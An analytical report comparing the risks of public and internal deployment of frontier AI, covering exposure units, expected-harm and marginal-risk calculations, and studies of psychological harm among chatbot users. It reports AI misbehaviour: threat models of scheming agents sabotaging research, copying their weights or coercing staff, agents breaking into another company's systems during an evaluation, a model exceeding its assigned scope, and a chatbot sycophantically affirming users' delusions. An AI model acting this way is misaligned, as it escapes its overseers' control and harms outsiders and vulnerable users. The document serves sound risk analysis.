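# Comparing the risks of public and internal deployment of frontier AI

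## Public and internal deployment, and the dispute over their stakes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that has trained one can release it to the public, share it with a few outside organisations, or keep it for its own staff. Researchers disagree about which of these choices carries the most risk. Some think the gravest risks come from models used inside the companies, where few outsiders can see them. Others think public use does more harm because it reaches many more people.

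The way companies train these models explains part of the concern about internal use. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes how a company builds a large computer and uses it to train a model to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of data. The company then applies further techniques, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), to draw out particular skills. OpenAI tracks how well a model predicts with a score called perplexity, where lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki stresses that it was far from clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and his examples include recent advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. A company therefore learns what a new model can do only after building it, and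 its own staff are the first people able to use those abilities.

### Three kinds of deployment

Public deployment means making a model available to anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface (a channel through which other companies' software sends the model requests). ChatGPT is the most familiar case. In September 2026 OpenAI presented a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which by its own account performs almost as well as its flagship at a fifth of the cost, according to the Albanian-language outlet Mesazhi, in *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?*

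Limited external deployment means giving a model to a small set of chosen outside organisations. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with AI companies to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks before release, according to a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). In a newer arrangement that fits this definition less neatly, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in its offices and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its employees have, Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

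In internal deployment, the company that built a model uses it for its own research, engineering or operations. The best-documented current example is Anthropic's use of Claude to help build the next Claude model.

Some authors define internal deployment more narrowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. This definition mostly still covers Anthropic's engineers when they work with a model that customers can also buy, because Stix and colleagues count the settings and prompts around a model as part of the "system", and companies often configure their own copies differently. According to Kwon and Casper, public versions usually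 refuse harmful requests and run behind content filters, while staff may work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may let it write to experimental code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems. Two deployments of the same model can therefore carry quite different risks.

A company's best internal model may also be more capable than anything the public can use, and the size of that lead is called the capability gap. The AI Frontiers commentator gave an example from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 while holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. More recently, the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read OpenAI's perplexity chart as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next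 internal model. The lead usually lasts for months, since each of the well-known models spends that long inside the company before release. Occasionally a model stays inside for longer, as when OpenAI dropped its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because, Mesazhi reported, the model went beyond its assigned scope too often in tests.

### The scale of each

OpenAI said on 29 September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, as the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The company also counts 2.5 million business users.

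The best public figure for internal use comes from Anthropic. About 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out a task in many steps, using software tools) were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to a Reuters story published in The Business Times as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion screening decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total.

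ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, or 40,000 for each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform, but users and agents are different kinds of thing, so hours are a somewhat fairer unit. Thirty thousand agents running around the clock accumulate about 22 million hours in a month, or a little over one minute per weekly ChatGPT user. The average user very likely spends more time than that with the chatbot each month, in which case people spend more hours with ChatGPT than agents spend working on Anthropic's platform. However, the agents' billion decisions over those 22 million hours amount to about 45 screened actions an hour, many of them presumably on the company's own code and experiments. Both companies supplied their own figures, and Anthropic's covers only one platform at one firm.

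There are also now more agents than people available to watch them. Anthropic economists Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### The claim that internal use carries the highest stakes

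In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, published an early and influential version of the case, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It criticised the common practice in large AI companies' safety policies of concentrating tests just before release. Regulators take this approach to cars, toys and medicines because the main danger falls on the customer, and METR conceded that it would suit AI too if most of the risk came from "malicious end-users or mass adoption". But it argued that a powerful model can endanger outsiders even if the company never sells it, and named three ways this could happen.

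- Theft. A hostile government or criminal group steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or the methods used to build it, and puts the model to harmful use. Tests before release do little about this.
- Misuse by insiders. Employees turn the model to ideological or practical ends of their own, in secret, before anyone outside knows that it exists.
- Agents pursuing unintended goals. An AI agent sabotages research, copies its own weights to outside computers, or persuades or coerces people into helping it. METR noted that this could begin during training.

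These routes differ in how much they count against internal deployment in particular. Theft is a risk of building frontier models at all, because it requires only that the weights exist. METR itself pointed out that a company can end the risk from use by withdrawing a public model or no longer using one internally, but that a model in storage remains worth stealing. Internal use adds to the risk of theft to the extent that more people and machines handle the weights. Misuse by insiders and misbehaviour by agents do depend on what the company does with the model day to day.

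METR concluded that testing before release is necessary but not sufficient, and that companies should test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use begins. It did not rank internal use as riskier than public use or give a probability for any of the three routes.

Stix and colleagues went further in April 2025, concentrating on two scenarios other than theft. In one, a company unknowingly uses a "scheming" AI system, one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, to do AI research. The system gains access to computing power and other resources as the company hands over more of the work, and nobody notices until control is lost. In the other, the AI behaves as intended, but automated research speeds up inside one company until it has capabilities that no one else has. The company accumulates power, unseen, on a scale that could disrupt democratic institutions. Both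 scenarios involve very capable AI in the hands of a few people or of agents with wide permissions, and the number of users hardly matters to either.

Stix and colleagues wrote that the risks of internal deployment could be significant, "potentially superseding those posed by previously externally deployed AI systems", depending on how well the company governs such use. This compares future internal systems with past public ones, and leaves open how an internal model of 2026 compares with a public model of 2026 that a billion people use. A few months later, a commentator in AI Frontiers made the claim flatly, describing the most capable systems, which companies have reason to keep to themselves, as "the ones that pose the biggest risks to society". The commentator argued that a thief who takes a released model stays months behind, while one who takes an internal model catches up at once,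 and that a corrupted model that helps to train its successors can pass its flaws on to them.

Kwon and Casper also argue that internal deployment is "upstream" of external deployment, because what a company does with its best models today determines which public models exist tomorrow, and how soon. There is more evidence for this now than when they wrote. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the gain. A faster pace is not itself a harm, but it gives everyone outside the company less time to prepare.

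### The case for public use as the greater danger

The reply to these arguments uses several measures of danger, which the two sides tend to confuse. Exposure is the amount of contact through which harm can arise, counted in users, conversations or hours of agent activity. Realized harm is harm that has already happened. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Tail risk is the risk from improbable, extremely bad outcomes.

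Using those terms, the following counterargument reconstructs the general position of people who put present harms first. The wording is not any single author's.

1. Public deployment creates vastly more exposure than internal deployment. A single chatbot reaches 1.2 billion people a week, while internal use involves one company's staff and agents.
2. Public deployment has already caused realized harm, through misuse, through persuasion and through its psychological effects on some users, and there are records of it.
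3. Catastrophe from internal deployment is conjecture. None has occurred, and its probability rests on scenarios.
4. Where one harm is documented and widespread and another is conjectural, the documented harm has the first claim on attention and on safeguards.
5. Therefore public deployment carries the higher stakes, at least for now.

Writers on the other side supply some of the best support for this. Kwon and Casper observe that a company can vet and dismiss the employees who use an internal system, whereas the users of a public one are anonymous. The AI Frontiers commentator's remark about months of internal use also supports it, because if most models reach the public soon afterwards, unscreened users gain access to most dangerous abilities too.

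Public deployment involves far more contact between people and AI, but harm also depends on how often that contact goes wrong and how badly. Unlike a chatbot, an internal agent may be able to run code on its maker's servers and start a training run, so internal deployment could pose a greater risk even with far fewer hours of use.

The premise about documented harm is weak for another reason. Outsiders can observe public use more easily than internal use, because users complain about public products, researchers study them, and journalists investigate them. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals, and that outsiders learn about it only when a company chooses to tell them. A company can also limit what an invited investigator publishes. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted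 most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. Part of the difference between the two records therefore reflects what outsiders can observe, and a shortage of recorded internal harm is weaker evidence of safety than the same shortage would be for a public product.

It was fairer to call harm from internal deployment "conjecture" in early 2025 than it is now. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an evaluation, so harm to outsiders from unreleased models is now documented. The incident was far from a catastrophe, so catastrophic harm can still be called conjecture. Anthropic's 21,000 blocked actions are even weaker evidence, since a filter may stop a harmless action.

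The remaining rule, that documented harm comes first, is about priorities, so more data on chatbots or agents would not establish it. Someone who goes by expected harm will reject it whenever an unproven outcome is bad enough to make up for its low probability, and someone who gives special weight to tail risk will reject it at even lower probabilities.

Kwon and Casper's point that internal use is upstream of public release complicates both camps' positions, because some harms do not belong cleanly to either kind of deployment. Suppose an internal agent introduces a subtle bias into the model it is helping to train, and the company releases that model to the public without noticing. The bias would harm people through the public product, so an investigator who classified harms by where they occurred would attribute the harm to public deployment, even though it could have been prevented easily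 only inside the company.

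## Deciding what to count and against what baseline

Two analysts who agree on every fact about a company's models can still disagree about which deployment is more dangerous if they count different things. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected amount of harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. They stress that this amount depends on the users and conditions as well as the system. The public and internal deployments of a single model therefore need separate totals.

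### The basic formula

Many AI harms recur, as road accidents do, and for these the calculation reduces to one multiplication:

> expected harm = exposure × rate × severity

Exposure is the amount of contact, and the rate is the number of cases of harm per unit of that contact. Severity is how bad an average case is, in a unit that works for different harms, such as deaths, days in hospital or money lost. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists reach, duration and reversibility as what determines a harm's consequences, and all three belong under severity. A case is more severe if it affects a whole hospital rather than a single patient, or if the damage is permanent rather than temporary.

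This product is exposure-weighted expected harm. Some of it would happen without the AI, so an analyst who wants to know what the deployment itself adds must subtract that part:

> added harm = exposure × (rate with the AI − rate without it) × severity

Suppose a company's chatbot has 20 million users. Each year, 30 in every 100,000 of them suffer a certain harm, and each case leads to 10 days in hospital. Without the chatbot, 25 in every 100,000 of the same people would have suffered it. So 6,000 users are harmed each year, but the chatbot is responsible for only 1,000 of those cases, or 10,000 days in hospital. If these cases have already happened, the 1,000 are the chatbot's attributable harm.

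The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to exposure. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think this is likely for accidents such as bad health advice. The assumption works less well for deliberate misuse, since a million extra users may include nobody who wants to build a weapon. For a disaster that one agent could cause, the natural unit of exposure is one company operating for one year, and the rate is the yearly probability of the disaster.

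### The unit of exposure

Older industries settled on their units long ago. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. A passenger's risk grows with time in the air, while a reactor puts people nearby at risk for as long as it runs, even if they don't buy its electricity.

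AI use has no agreed unit of measurement, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison between public and internal deployment. Suppose the invented company has 2,000 staff, who each start 50 conversations a week and together run 20,000 agents around the clock. Its public users each have five conversations a week, and one in a hundred also runs an agent for half an hour. Only 1,000 of the agents, all internal, can change the company's training code.

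| Weekly exposure | Public deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million | 2,000 |
| Conversations | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Agent-hours | 100,000 | 3.36 million |
| Agents able to change training code | 0 | 1,000 |

Public deployment has 10,000 times as many users, and internal deployment has about 34 times as many agent-hours. Both statements are correct.

User numbers are the easiest to obtain and suit harms that fall on the user, but someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to the chatbot all night. Counting conversations, or better still hours of conversation, corrects for that. Agent-hours suit harms that an AI causes by acting, such as deleting files or breaking into a computer, but an hour spent summarising documents counts the same as an hour spent inside the security system.

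Counting permissions comes closest to measuring what makes some agents dangerous, but permissions are also the hardest to count. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system may call on other AI systems and change the code they depend on, so it is hard to say where one system ends and another begins. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found little practical guidance on drawing such boundaries for frontier AI.

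The choice of exposure unit doesn't change the estimated harm if the analyst knows the rate per unit. The invented chatbot's 1,000 added cases a year are 5 per 100,000 users, or about one per 5.2 million conversations, and multiplying either rate by its own exposure gives 1,000 again. The unit matters when nobody knows the rate and people treat exposure as a stand-in for harm, or when an analyst carries a rate from one setting to another, because an agent's error rate on public tasks may not hold for internal ones. It makes sense to choose, for each kind of harm, the unit that rises and falls most closely with it. Adding harms together requires a shared measure of harm, such as days in hospital, because users and agent-hours cannot be summed.

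### The period

Suppose the invented company's agents have a 0.01% chance this year of causing a disaster that injures a million people, each as badly as one of the harmed chatbot users. The expected harm is 100 injured people, compared with 1,000 from the chatbot. If both risks stay constant, the ranking is the same over a longer period, because the expected harm from each over ten years is close to ten times as much.

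Now suppose that the chance of disaster doubles every year as the agents gain abilities and permissions, while the chatbot's annual harm stays level. The cumulative expected harm from internal deployment overtakes that from public deployment in the sixth year. Over ten years it comes to roughly 100,000 people, against 10,000 for the chatbot. This reversal depends on the doubling continuing, which nobody can check in advance.

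Estimating risk over a single year keeps the estimate close to the data. Models and safeguards change within months, so a rate from 2026 may be a poor guide to 2030. But one year is too short for harms that appear late or cannot be undone, such as a flaw that passes from one model into its successors. A reasonable compromise is to take one year of deployment and follow its consequences for as long as they last. This still misses growth in future deployments, so anyone who expects rapid growth should add a longer forecast and state the assumed growth rate.

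### The baseline

The subtraction in the formula requires an estimate of what would happen without the deployment. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for open models, whose weights anyone can download, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. A model that repeats what an attacker could read on Wikipedia adds little marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

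They recommend six steps for assessing any kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models can be adapted to depict a particular person, need no expert, and in many cases run on a phone or laptop.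 The judgement on security flaws, made in early 2024, looks doubtful now that AI agents have broken into a company's systems, although the paper did expect marginal risk to change as capabilities and defences did.

For the same reason, harm seen among users is not the same as harm caused by the model. People in difficulty may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Suppose that the harm in the invented example strikes only 15 in every 100,000 people in the general population. An analyst who used that figure as the baseline would blame the chatbot for 3,000 cases. The correct figure is 1,000, because the people who chose the chatbot were already at higher risk. If users were healthier than average, a general-population baseline would understate the harm instead. OpenAI's figures on distress among ChatGPT users raise this problem.

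Internal deployment needs a baseline too, because employees could sabotage research or leak secrets before AI agents existed. Some of the harm that agents do will replace harm that people would have done. But the baseline is probably close to zero for an agent that attacks an outside company on its own initiative. Subtracting the baseline will therefore usually remove a larger share of the harm recorded among public users than of the harm done by internal agents.

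People disagree more about whether the baseline should include other AI models. Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones, on the reasoning that the total risk would hardly rise. This may be true of some misuse, if criminals know about the less protected model and can easily switch to it. It is less plausible for AI agents that escape control. If one company's model has a 1% chance of escaping, a similar model at a second company roughly doubles the chance that one escapes.

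Including rival models in the baseline tends to make public deployment look safer, because many users would otherwise have gone to another chatbot. The effect on internal deployment is much smaller. This baseline also allows total risk to grow unnoticed. In an example adapted from the LessWrong discussion *marginal risk is bs*, three companies each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is 99.2%. Without one of the companies it would be 96%, so each can claim to add only about three percentage points.

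*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, which assumes a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every new model can look safe even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with standard tools such as web search but warns against comparing a new model with every model already in circulation, since some lack adequate safeguards.

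The pre-AI baseline is the better default for ranking a company's own deployments, and the analyst should use it for both public and internal ones. A comparison with rivals is still useful to a company that wants to know what its withdrawal would achieve. Either comparison can go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a comparison made on release day does not settle how much harm will follow, because users may later modify the model and remove its protections.

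### Assigning a harm to public or internal deployment

Most harms are easy to assign to one type of deployment. If a customer uses a chatbot to write a scam, the harm counts toward public deployment, and if an employee misuses an unreleased model, it counts toward internal deployment. For harder cases, it helps to ask which deployment the company would have had to give up to prevent the harm.

Incidents in training and testing are hard to classify because Kwon and Casper treat internal deployment as separate from development, when a system is not yet doing operational work. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so on a strict reading it counts as neither public nor internal deployment. A company that only sold models to the public would still have to test them. But the company had sole control of the agents, no customer was involved, and the controls that might have stopped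 them are the ones that internal agents need. The best solution is to count such incidents as internal but list them separately, so that anyone who prefers the narrower definition can exclude them.

A model in storage is already worth stealing, as METR noted, so each type of deployment accounts only for the theft risk it adds. If thieves have a 2% chance a year of stealing a model from storage and a 3% chance once thousands of internal agents and staff are working with it, internal deployment adds one percentage point. Public deployment likewise accounts for any risk added by running the model on more servers for customers.

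Limited external deployment should be counted separately. People outside the company use the model, as in public deployment, but they are few and identifiable, as in internal deployment. Counting it as either one would distort the comparison, especially when a company gives its partners a stronger model than the public can buy.

Some disasters that harm the public start inside the company, as when an internal AI agent biases a model that the company then releases. Classifying these disasters by where the victims are hides their origin, but classifying them by origin alone would make all harm from public models internal, because every public model began inside a company. A narrower rule avoids both problems by counting harm as internal in origin only if it would not have happened had people done the same work on the model without AI agents.

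Even then, the company could have prevented the harm by giving up either deployment, so the harm should be listed as shared by both. An analyst should count it once when adding up all harm, but count it in full against a deployment when estimating the benefit of stopping only that one.

### Benefits

A rate of harm on its own can make a useful product look bad. If the invented chatbot harms 5 people in every 100,000 but persuades 20 others to see a doctor in time to avoid the same harm, it reduces the total number of cases. Comparison with a careful baseline would show this, because the rate of harm would be lower with the AI than without it. An analyst should still report how many people were helped and how many were harmed, because the two groups are different people and the net figure doesn't show how many were harmed.

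The formula leaves out other benefits, such as time saved or faster medical research. Koessler and colleagues consider these benefits when deciding how much risk is acceptable, not when measuring the risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or account for what is lost by not releasing a model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis, the obvious remedy, works poorly when uncertainty is great or harms are hard to measure.

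Public and internal deployment also distribute benefits differently. Users of a public chatbot get much of the benefit and bear much of the risk. When a company uses its best model internally, the company benefits first, while outsiders bear part of the risk and may benefit only later, through better products or safer models.

### Comparing like with like

The most common error is to compare the actual harm from one kind of deployment with the possible harm from the other. In the invented company, someone worried about internal deployment might compare the agents' million potential victims with the chatbot's 1,000 actual ones and conclude that internal use is a thousand times worse. Someone worried about the chatbot might compare its 1,000 victims with the agents' zero and conclude that internal use is safe. The proper comparison is 1,000 against zero for the past year and 1,000 against 100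 for the coming year, since a 0.01% chance of a disaster with a million victims gives 100 expected victims. The chatbot's figure for the coming year should also include the expected harm from disasters that public users might cause, which the record of past cases leaves out.

Comparisons of public and internal deployment can also mislead by counting safeguards on only one side. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual distinction in safety engineering between inherent risk, before any safeguards, and residual risk, after them. Records of public harm come from chatbots with their filters switched on, so they measure residual risk. Many scenarios about internal agents leave out the monitoring that companies apply to those agents, so they describe something closer to inherent risk. A like-for-like comparison would either add the monitoring to the scenarios or estimate what the chatbots would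 do without their filters.

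## Estimating psychological harm among public users

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy and poor judgement). About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. It now has 1.2 billion weekly users.

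| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million users | Of 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign. At 1.2 billion users, the table represents between 1.8 million people, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 4.4 million, if nobody were counted twice.

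The last column assumes that the 2025 rates still hold in 2026. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved and its user base shifted, and ChatGPT has gained about 400 million weekly users since. These new users may differ from earlier ones in age, country and reasons for using a chatbot. OpenAI has also replaced its models, and people may confide more or less in the new ones.

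These are counts of people whose messages a classifier flagged as worrying. Some of those people were not in trouble, and many of the rest would have been in trouble even if they had never used ChatGPT. The conversations may have helped some of them.

### False alarms

Rare conditions are hard to count with an imperfect detector. Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 80% of them flags 4. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 10 false alarms, so only 4 of the roughly 14 users it flags are real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, which compares its measurements to medical tests for rare diseases and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

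Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can work backwards from the reported share to the true one:

> true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the same invented error rates, the estimated share of users who show signs of suicidal planning falls from 0.15% (1.8 million people) to about 0.06% (750,000). If the false-alarm rate is one in 10,000 instead, the corrected estimate is 2.1 million, because the detector misses more people than it wrongly flags. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate, so outsiders cannot make the correction, and the true number could be well below or somewhat above the published one.

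### Comparison with the general population

Many people think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot. In the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and about 1.4% say they made a plan. Those figures are yearly, while OpenAI's is weekly. If everyone who made a plan spent a single week planning suicide, about 0.03% of adults would be doing so in a given week. If the planning lasted five or six weeks on average, the share would be about 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's.

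OpenAI's rate is therefore roughly what one might see if ChatGPT's users resembled American adults and people with suicidal plans usually mentioned them to ChatGPT. Presumably many don't, which would make the true rate among users higher than the one OpenAI detects. But ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers, so a survey of American adults is only a rough guide. Even a rate clearly above the survey's could reflect who chooses to use ChatGPT rather than harm caused by ChatGPT.

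### What chatbots write to people in distress

Harm also depends on how the model replies. OpenAI said a 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. These scores do not describe ordinary use. For ordinary use, OpenAI published the reduction but not the starting level, so nobody outside the company can work out how many bad replies remain. The standards are also debatable in places, because clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

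Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for three ways a conversation could reduce a person's control over their own life: by distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, or making personal decisions for them, such as what to write to a partner. A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software then summarised groups of similar cases so that the researchers did not have to read individual users' chats.

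Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe types, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases Claude agreed emphatically, over dozens of messages, that a user was the target of a conspiracy or had a divine identity. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential of some type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. People who ask a chatbot for personal advice therefore bear most of this risk.

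In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was above average even where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, and it fell well below average only where they had acted on Claude's advice or judgement and often regretted it. A company that relied on satisfaction scores or complaints would therefore miss much of this harm. Training on such ratings could make the harm worse, although Sharma and colleagues found that a scoring model of the kind used in training neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies much.

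The study mostly measures the potential for harm. It found signs that a user had come to hold a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted in a way they regretted in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice rarely come back to say so. Errors by the rating model could make the figures too high or too low. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" would count as agreement.

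The study also has no baseline. A friend, an online forum or a fortune-teller may encourage the same belief, and the researchers had no way to observe what a user would have done without Claude. The rates rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed. (They also discuss how such effects might add up to a gradual loss of human influence over society, which is a different kind of harm.)

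### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns people to chatbots by chance, so differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect the kind of people who choose to use one. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the largest trial of ChatGPT in 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the results for 981 people, who were asked to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People using either voice version had slightly better outcomes than those using text, though the advantage faded among heavy users.

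The trial is better known for finding that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. But the participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain it.

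*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of an open model, Llama, whose internal workings had been adjusted to range from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions made people more attached. Participants who used them rated their sadness at parting about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale and were more likely to want an AI companion in future. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and the typical model released in 2025 was only a little cooler than that.

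Warmth made no measurable difference to mental health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). Participants assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That comparison leaves out people who did not use a chatbot, so the researchers approximated them with 1,506 people who had spoken to the AI only once. The people who discussed emotional topics did no worse than this group, but the two groups were not randomly assigned. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations with a chatbot may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm.

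Two trials compared chatbot use with something else. One, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned 183 people to either chat daily with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the larger trials.

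In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. This difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

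This trial is the best available evidence that everyday chatbot use causes some harm, but it has weaknesses. A fifth of the participants dropped out, including 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who expected a break from AI to help them may have reported that it did. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably left out the people who depend on it most.

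Longer studies have to rely on observation. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up intense use reported less time with other people and lower wellbeing. However, the researchers measured continued use, time with others and later wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have come first. The results fit the loneliness finding from Zhao and colleagues but add little evidence about cause.

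These trials are too small to provide much evidence about rare, severe harm. At the worldwide suicide rate, which the World Health Organization estimates at roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, we would expect one suicide in about 18 years among 625 participants.

### Cases in clinics

Doctors have described individual patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Some of the messages suggested that she had supernatural powers.

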